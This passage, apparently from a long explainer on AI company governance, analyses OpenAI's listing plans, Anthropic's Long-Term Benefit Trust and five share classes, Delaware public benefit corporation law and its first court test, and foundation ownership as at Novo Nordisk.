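On the day of the recapitalization, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI, given how much capital it would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) still described the listing as expected. Bracy and Aguilar wrote that it could value the company at up to $1 trillion.

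A listing would not by itself change who appoints the directors. New shareholders would buy a claim on profits, while the foundation would keep its Class N stock. A listing would require 21 days' notice to California only if it involved a change of control or another event that requires such notice.

It would make the foundation's ordinary shares much easier to sell. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, before any dilution from new shares. The foundation could sell all of it to pay for grants and still choose every director of the company. If it did, it would resemble the trust at Lantern, with control rights and almost no economic rights. Its directors would find it easier to put safety ahead of profit, but the foundation would also lose less if they ran the business badly.

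The larger effect of a stock market listing might be on OpenAI's staff. In 2023, a pending sale of employee shares gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. After a listing, employees and the managers whose pay depends on the share price would see within minutes how much each delayed model lowered it. But employees who had already sold their shares would have less to lose when the committee halted a release.

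Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before it goes public. They present this mainly as protection for investors, who may not realise that a charity can put its mission ahead of the share price. Disclosure could also strengthen the foundation, because investors who were clearly warned before buying shares that the committee could halt a profitable product would have a weaker complaint if it did.

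## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has narrower powers than OpenAI's foundation, which chooses every director of the company it controls and owns about a quarter of the shares. The LTBT's trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but they have no financial stake in the company and do not manage it. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, they have shared control with the founders, who hold a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

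### The 2023 design

An early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. The company then spent two years looking for weaknesses in the design before it created the trust in 2023.

The trust holds its own class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. That number would rise over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so it could correct mistakes, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult. Investors received their own new board seat at the same time.

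The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on rare, high-stakes ones. They might, for example, make sure the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

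Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The warning doesn't give the trust power to block these steps, but it gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, and they must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A trustee can therefore stay over the objections of Anthropic's executives, as long as the other trustees agree.

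### How the board seats were filled

In 2024 the trust elected one of five directors. It was due to elect two from that July and three from November, according to a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post. The post raises the concern that the trust might never gain real power, but describes this timetable as reassuring.

The trustees took much longer to use their new rights. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, also on LessWrong, criticized them for not replacing Luke Muehlhauser after he left the board. Their appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when they elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to a board that had grown to seven. That was seventeen months after the date in the press report, although still within the original four-year limit. The right to fill a seat did not require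 the trustees to do so by a set date, and a careful search takes time. But until April, directors whom the trust had not chosen made up at least half of the board.

The new majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors elected by the trust, resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as loops explains. If the two groups had disagreed about delaying a model, he could have decided. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, though the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling it.

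### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling for $83 each. The public offering and a private sale alongside it brought the company about $117 billion after costs, by the company's estimate in Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of shares:

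| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
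| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Anthropic's Class N stock gives its holders part ownership of the business but no votes, whereas OpenAI's foundation uses its Class N stock to control OpenAI's board. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all or mostly as Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer.

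A supplier without a vote still has influence. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, and Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but adds that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them against Anthropic.

The founders' company is called Founder LLC. Its first members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, along with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told The Next Web that it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder.

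### An ordinary vote and a board election

Suppose investors propose that Anthropic publish a yearly account of the trust's advice. Holders of 90% of the Class A votes support it, but the founders use their Class F votes to oppose it. Class A has 49.9% of the total vote and Class F has 50.1%, so the supporters have about 44.9% of the total. The founders and the remaining Class A holders have about 55.1%, so the proposal fails.

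The same split in votes applies to three of the seven board seats. If every Class A holder backed a rival candidate for one of these seats, the founders' candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The trust uses its Class T share to fill the other four seats, and the founders' Class F shares give them no say over those seats. If the trust's four directors want to delay a model and the other three want to release it, the four can win an ordinary board vote. The founders' 50.1% and the trust's power over the board apply to different decisions, so they cannot be added together.

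### When founders disagree or leave

A majority of the continuing founders decides how Founder LLC votes its share. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome. In the example above, 90% of all votes would then support the proposal, and it would pass.

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Control could therefore become very concentrated. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could direct a majority of the general vote.

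When Class F ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups serving three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, compares this to US Senate elections. An investor who bought most of the voting shares would need more than one election to replace all the directors outside the trust's control. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should become more important as the founders leave.

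Anthropic has also planned for someone who is not bound by its mission obtaining the Class T share. Directors would still have a legal duty under the company's rules to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but the new holder could choose those directors.

### Who can override the trust

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, though Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required supermajority grew as the trust gained power over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that experience would accumulate and that commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

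Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who with Idan Reiter compared AI developers to Ben & Jerry's, sees such an override as a strength. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts the dispute behind the comparison. In 2021 the ice-cream maker's independent directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner, although the parent company, Unilever, objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

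Fried argues that Anthropic's trustees would avoid such a fight because investors could remove them. The threat of removal protects investors from reckless trustees, but it could also discourage trustees who had good reason to stop a profitable product. Fried also acknowledges that nobody has tested the arrangement under pressure.

The listing changed who can carry out that threat. On any vote that counts Class F, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

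Anthropic's employees can have a say over one of the trust's four directors, known as the "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors for that role, but it exempts companies that someone else controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

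The designated seat matters because it turns a three–three split into a four–three majority for the trust. A committee that includes a founder could therefore keep the trust from seating its deciding director if the employees agreed. Employees might side with the trust, but their vote checks the founders only if enough of them are willing to oppose the people who run the company. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees supported the chief executive.

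Founder control also changes the case for having a trust. In 2023, Anthropic presented the trust as a way to make directors answer to someone other than investors. Class F now protects the founders from investors without the trustees' help, and it would let the founders elect the whole board if Class T did not exist. The trust's separate contribution is to restrain the founders and preserve some independence after they leave. It will restrain them poorly if they can easily win over the staff.

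An open attempt to override the trustees would hurt the founders, because customers, regulators and employees would see that they had rejected the people they chose to protect the mission. A founder who expected this might compromise earlier, so the trustees could have more influence than their formal powers suggest.

### Who can enforce the trust's terms

An outside investor who believes the trustees are ignoring the trust's purpose usually cannot sue over it. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that much throughout the case. The calculation leaves out Class F and any shares the trustees own. The trustees, Anthropic and Founder LLC can each enforce the terms without meeting this test.

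The threshold is very high for a company of this size. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by a block of 846.8 million that is about 5% of the total. Even if half the shares carried no votes, 10% of the rest would cost about $70 billion at the offer price. Several large funds could combine their holdings to reach it, but Amazon and Google could not help much with non-voting shares.

Early critics feared that enforcement by stockholders was a hidden way to control the trust. According to the post on Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, an independent person later said that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. On that reading, the high threshold protects the trustees from harassment by investors who dislike their decisions. It also means that most of those with standing to complain are the trustees themselves or the company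 they oversee. Members of the public, whom the trust exists to benefit, do not have standing.

### Decisions about releasing models

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. Its trustees advise the company and choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives run the business. In a disagreement about a model, the trust's view could prevail only through the directors and then the executives.

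Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, management makes most decisions about how to assess and contain the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for a model can go ahead.

The policy makes an exception when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model would add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI already creates. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document that sets out this reasoning. A developer under competitive pressure is likely to find such an argument attractive, so the approval right applies at a dangerous point in the process. But the right comes from a company policy, so it is less protected than the trust's right to elect directors, which is in the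 charter.

Sharma also questions how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between its managers, board and trust. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, says he has seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The directors could replace a chief executive who ignored them, but that is a drastic way to resolve a dispute over one product.

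Anthropic could at least afford a pause for now. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. With the $117 billion from its share sales, it had several times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September, so it could lose a full quarter's revenue and still pay them. The longer-term pressure is greater because Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion in all, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

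### Has the trust changed anything?

In 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon terms because it would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *The Trust*, an anonymous blog essay, argues that Anthropic's unusual governance was built to resist shareholders, not this kind of government pressure.

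That distinction is sound, because trustees can elect directors who are willing to lose a contract but cannot stop the government from cancelling one. The refusal is also weak evidence that the trust affected Anthropic's behaviour, since the founders might have made the same choice without it. The trustees give their advice in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they pressed for the refusal or what they thought of Anthropic's revisions to its safety commitments.

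Whether Anthropic would slow development on its own is disputed. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The trust has a reason to care about this condition, since its purpose is to benefit humanity, not to preserve Anthropic's market share. But a trustee who agreed with the founders that a safe company must stay at the frontier could support the condition without betraying that purpose.

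So far, the trust has most visibly affected who sits on the board. Its appointees in October 2026 were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. Ordinary shareholders might have elected people with similar careers, so these appointments do not show that the trust is pursuing a different policy.

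### Secrecy, independence and expertise

The trust had existed for about three years before outsiders could read its governing agreement. Loops complained in early October 2026 that this agreement and a related voting agreement were secret, and that the trust did not have to file public reports. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, made similar criticisms on 22 October, when Anthropic was already meeting potential investors.

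Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly four days later. Anyone can now check the rules for enforcing the trust, which addresses part of the complaint. The agreement does not show how the trustees use their powers, a weakness the trust shares with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The founders' influence over the trust began with the choice of its members. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who then selected their successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

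One trustee also left to join Anthropic. A trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid offending its executives, though the move does not prove that this trustee had been too friendly to the company. The trust's rules against financial interests are less effective if a trustee can expect a salary or shares later. A waiting period before a former trustee could work for the company would reduce this problem.

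The trustees' expertise has also shifted. The first five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original group at the listing. The other trustees were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with the fifth seat empty.

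Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members have relevant experience, particularly Fontaine and Stubbs, who have both advised on national security. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was no longer a trustee by October. None of the four remaining trustees built a career in AI safety research.

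Trustees who mainly choose directors need to recognise good ones and ask for competent advice, but they may not need to understand the details of a model's training. A lack of technical expertise matters more when Anthropic asks them to approve a Risk Report, because they must judge a technical argument prepared by the company's own staff. They could hire independent experts, or elect a safety researcher to the board's next vacant seat.

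### What other companies with unequal votes show

Founders have often kept control by holding shares with extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to finance professor Jay Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg. Across all newly listed companies, 41% had multiple share classes, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

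Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies with unequal voting rights had beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This is some reassurance for Anthropic's investors, but it does not prove that founder control caused the better returns. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are especially eager to buy, so promising companies may be more likely to have them. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder ages or loses touch with the business. The figures cover only investors' gains, so they do not show whether a company protected the public.

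Anthropic's design separates votes from ownership more than usual. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own about a tenth of the company. If their shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, they would have about 53% of the votes. If they then gave away 80% of their shares, and those shares carried only one vote each for the new owners, the founders would have about 17%. Class F shares let the founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares they give away.

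Investors accepted these terms. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. New buyers then paid about $81 billion in the public offering for shares that could not elect any director the founders opposed. A developer with strong demand for its shares can evidently raise this much without giving investors control. Less popular companies might not get the same terms, and investors may have trusted the founders more because they still owned a large stake.

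### The founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Each would transfer about $16 billion in shares to other owners and keep about $4 billion, for a total of about $112 billion given away.

If the founders keep these promises, they will have less to lose from a decision that lowers Anthropic's value. A $10 fall in the share price would cost a founder $2.4 billion before the gifts and $480 million afterwards. This would bring the founders somewhat closer to the trustees' position, as they would have control with a smaller financial interest. But $480 million is still a large loss, and a charity expecting the shares would also lose money. A founder could feel pressure to increase the value of the charity's gift even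 without wanting more money personally.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. The fund can give to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price but carry no votes, so they give the recipients and the public no control over Anthropic.

A return cap or a windfall clause would give the public a larger proportion of extreme profits. The fund holds about 5% of Anthropic however profitable the company becomes, unless sales or new shares change that proportion, and other shareholders keep the rest without limit. The fund is more useful than a cap or a windfall clause at ordinary levels of success, because it already has shares it can sell. But if AI makes one developer extraordinarily rich, shareholders will keep most of the money unless they choose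 to give it away or governments require them to.

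## Public benefit corporations and the legal duty to balance interests

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have a legal duty to weigh the public's interests, whoever appointed them. A company can be a PBC without a foundation or trust behind it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few PBCs with publicly traded shares. All three are much smaller than the two AI developers. A PBC with no foundation or trust depends mainly on the statute to protect its mission.

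### What directors must do

The Delaware Code requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be almost any good cause, such as religion or medicine, or the reduction of a harm. The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give this benefit when they balance it against other interests.

Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical software company, becomes a PBC whose stated benefit is safer software for schools. Its directors still have to decide whether to spend a year on testing at a cost of $5 million in profit. They could delay the product because schools would be safer, or release it because schools need it now and the company needs the money. Delaware law protects either decision if it meets three conditions:

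- The directors informed themselves before deciding.
- They had no conflict of interest.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock can therefore vote against an expensive delay and still count as disinterested.

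Delaware also lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, the PBC statute does not treat poor balancing by a director without a conflict of interest as disloyalty or bad faith, so the exemption can cover it.

This leniency is reasonable because judges are badly placed to decide how much profit a month of testing is worth. But it means the duty permits directors to protect the public while putting little pressure on them to do so. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review defence of the form, argues that boards which take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. That is probably true, but such boards might have considered the public even without the duty.

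### Reporting on the public benefit

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. It does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

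Anthropic publishes a public benefit report and has promised a new one every year, which is more than the law requires. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees otherwise advise the company in private.

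In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Her evidence includes more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found in widely used software with Claude's help. These discoveries benefit the public, but customers also pay for tools that find security flaws, so they are little evidence of what Anthropic would do if its interests conflicted with the public's. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". A list of the products Anthropic had delayed and the customers it had refused, with an estimate of the lost revenue, would be better evidence.

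### Who can sue over poor balancing

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit far cheaper to bring. At the offer price, 2% of its roughly 17 billion shares would cost about $28 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings to qualify. A charity that could never meet the 10% test for enforcing the LTBT's terms could afford to sue over balancing, although it would still have to overcome the protections for directors.

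People whom a PBC harms cannot bring this claim, since its directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them. One argument for this rule is that those people often want opposite things. A data centre's neighbours may want it closed while its workers want it kept open, and directors who owed a duty to both groups could be sued whatever they decided. The neighbours can still sue for nuisance, and a customer can sue over a defective product. But they must show that the company broke a rule that applies to every business, because its promise to benefit the public gives them no additional right.

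Enforcement therefore falls to shareholders, who usually lose money when a company does more for the public. A large pension fund might be an exception, since it may own shares in many other businesses that an AI accident would damage.

### The first court decision

As of 2025, legal scholars could not find any case that had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most major disputes about American companies, issued its first decision on how PBC directors must balance interests in a sale of control, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

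MPower was short of cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered it $20 million. In return, they would convert the debt it owed them into shares, raising their combined stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, as the legal blog post *Delaware Chancery* (2026) explains. If every other holder's stake shrank in proportion, an investor with 10% of MPower would have been left with about 2%.

Some investors sued. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they accepted that the committee of directors that evaluated the deal was independent and disinterested, but argued that it had still breached its duties.

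Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as the Revlon duty after a 1986 case. A court has since held that this duty does not apply to PBCs, whose directors "can and must" balance other interests too, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) puts it. The judge suggested that courts might examine sales of control more closely than other PBC decisions, but dismissed all the claims under the statutory protection without specifying what closer examination would involve, as the law firm Reed Smith notes.

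The investors' complaint was about their own losses, so the decision does not show how a court would treat directors who neglected the public. The PBC form does give directors more freedom to refuse a buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk as the owner of a public forum in 2022, but could not lawfully have refused such a high offer. The directors of a PBC could have refused it. This weakens one cause of the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described, because a PBC's board can reject a bidder who plans to drop the company's social commitments. But shareholders who wanted the higher price can still vote for new directors at the next election.

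The same freedom protects a board that accepts a poor offer. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* concludes that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". The firm advises companies on becoming public benefit corporations and worked on Anthropic's share offering, so it has reason to welcome this result, but its reading fits the statute.

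### Leaving the form

Delaware once required holders of two-thirds of an existing company's voting shares to approve its conversion to a PBC, under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). Lawmakers removed this requirement in 2020. Conversion now follows the general rule for changing a charter. The board must propose the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Veeva, which had listed as an ordinary company in 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

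The amendment also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. A majority of votes, say 60%, can now convert a company into a PBC, and a different 60% can later convert it back. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, two law professors, question what value the statute provides given this freedom. The commitment offers little protection against a majority of shareholders who want more profit, because they can vote to drop it.

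The board has to propose the change, so Anthropic and OpenAI are better protected than most PBCs. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% could win a majority vote, but the trust elects most of the directors who would have to call that vote. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's whole board.

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how little notice the public may get when a developer has no such protection. In 2023 it became a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of doing significant good for society and the environment overall. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of that impact and a public report, according to The Decoder.

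xAI quietly gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. This ended the social and environmental obligations that came with the status, which had lasted little more than a year. The episode does not show whether those obligations ever affected xAI's decisions. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC a year later, and the change became widely known only after CNBC reported on filings with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes.

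### The B Corp certificate

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps, which are companies certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses social and environmental performance. The confusion is understandable because B Lab also developed the original benefit corporation (Brakman Reiser, *A Tall Order*, 2026). Maryland was the first state to enact that form, in 2010, and 36 others have followed, according to the Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*.

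Etsy, the online marketplace for crafts, lost its B Corp certification in 2017. Losing certification may hurt a company's reputation, but it does not change the directors' legal duties, which come from the company's charter and state law. Delaware does not require PBCs to obtain any certification. Certification can still complement the legal duties, because B Lab, which issues it, can examine a company's conduct even when no shareholder wants to sue. But B Lab's only penalty is to withdraw this voluntary certification.

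### What studies of PBCs have found

*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* examined the 55 companies that became public benefit corporations (PBCs) in the first three months Delaware offered the form. In *The Future or Fancy?*, the law professors Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) later studied whether venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, would invest in PBCs. This is a useful test because such investors expect high returns and can easily choose a company without a public mission.

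Dorff and colleagues found that PBCs were gaining acceptance as investments that could earn an adequate return, but that PBC status might be only a secondary factor in investors' decisions. This is encouraging for founders who worry that a public mission will scare off capital, but less so for anyone who hopes that the form restrains profit-seeking. Investors may care little about PBC status because they expect the duty to cost them almost nothing, or because they know they could vote to remove the status.

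The study also predicted that investment in PBCs would remain concentrated in smaller, newly formed firms in the medium term. OpenAI and Anthropic are large exceptions, but there are few other large PBCs, which suggests that the prediction has otherwise held up fairly well. The two companies' success in raising money may be due more to demand for AI than to any change in how investors view PBCs.

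*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study of listed companies, is more sceptical, concluding that the statute's default rules, which apply unless a company's charter changes them, have "significant limitations that undermine their commitment value". This supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to add their own controls. It is harder to tell whether listed PBCs perform better or worse than other companies, because there are so few that one firm's bad year could change the average.

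Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's paper *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, argues that Delaware wrote its statute for profit-making businesses that add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI began with a mission and adopted the form to legitimise profit. Balancing gives the public more weight in an ordinary company, but it gives shareholders more weight in a business whose contracts had put its mission ahead of investors. Under OpenAI's agreements with the two states, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but they must still balance interests in other decisions.

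### AI Now's comparison of three developers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published Lévesque's study of corporate structure on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The study compares what Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic promise with what they do. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, which allows a comparison with the two PBCs. OpenAI has changed its structure, so it can also be compared with itself over time.

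Lévesque concludes that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to honour their public missions. Three companies are enough to support this, because one clear failure at a company with a special structure would prove it. Lévesque also concludes that all three companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest, which needs more evidence because a single clear exception would disprove it.

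Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best candidate for an exception, because the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026. Anthropic could not have counted on that ruling when it refused. Google signed its own Pentagon deal despite internal opposition, which Turner, a former employee, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

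The contrast between Google and Anthropic is what one would expect if the PBC form mattered, but it is weak evidence because the companies also differ in their founders, staff and size. Anthropic was not refusing military work in general, either. Through a lawsuit, Biddle (2026) obtained records that show close ties between the military and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

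Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a less convincing exception. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could therefore grow faster than the company, unlike a fixed stake. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so other shareholders give up little until it sells the shares or gives them away. PBC status may help directors defend such gifts, because shareholders would find it hard to argue that helping the public was outside the company's purpose.

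Other evidence supports Lévesque. Voss reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, who elsewhere credits Anthropic with acting well at "substantial cost", thinks its share-sale filing played down its willingness to pay for safety. A company asking investors for money has an obvious reason to do that. Lévesque also stresses how much AI developers depend on outside capital, noting that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

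OpenAI's conduct is difficult to attribute to its legal form, either before or after it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It released ChatGPT without telling its board in advance while a nonprofit still had the residual claim, and it paused a major training run after the change. The later models were far more dangerous, so the pause does not show that the new structure was better.

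A stronger study would first list the kinds of decisions that put money and mission in conflict, such as product delays, military contracts and changes to safety policies. It would then estimate what each option would have cost and record every decision, including those in which the company gave up money. Without such a list, critics and companies can each choose accurate examples that support their side, whether broken promises or sacrifices.

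Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give campaigners new tools through shareholder activism and securities law. An investor who sues over a misleading statement about safety does not have to prove that directors balanced interests badly. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose more as a public company because investors will ask more questions. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This rule would cover startups that never promised to benefit the public and those that abandoned that promise.

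## Companies owned by foundations, from Novo Nordisk to Mozilla

A majority of shareholders can usually vote to end a PBC's public purpose once its board proposes the change. The outside shareholders of a foundation-owned company have much less power, because they can neither outvote the foundation nor buy it. Foundation ownership is uncommon in the United States but old and widespread in northern Europe. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's hundred largest companies. Researchers can therefore study decades of results from many such companies, a record the AI developers do not yet have.

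### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Anyone can buy its shares, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025), Novo Holdings has more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes.

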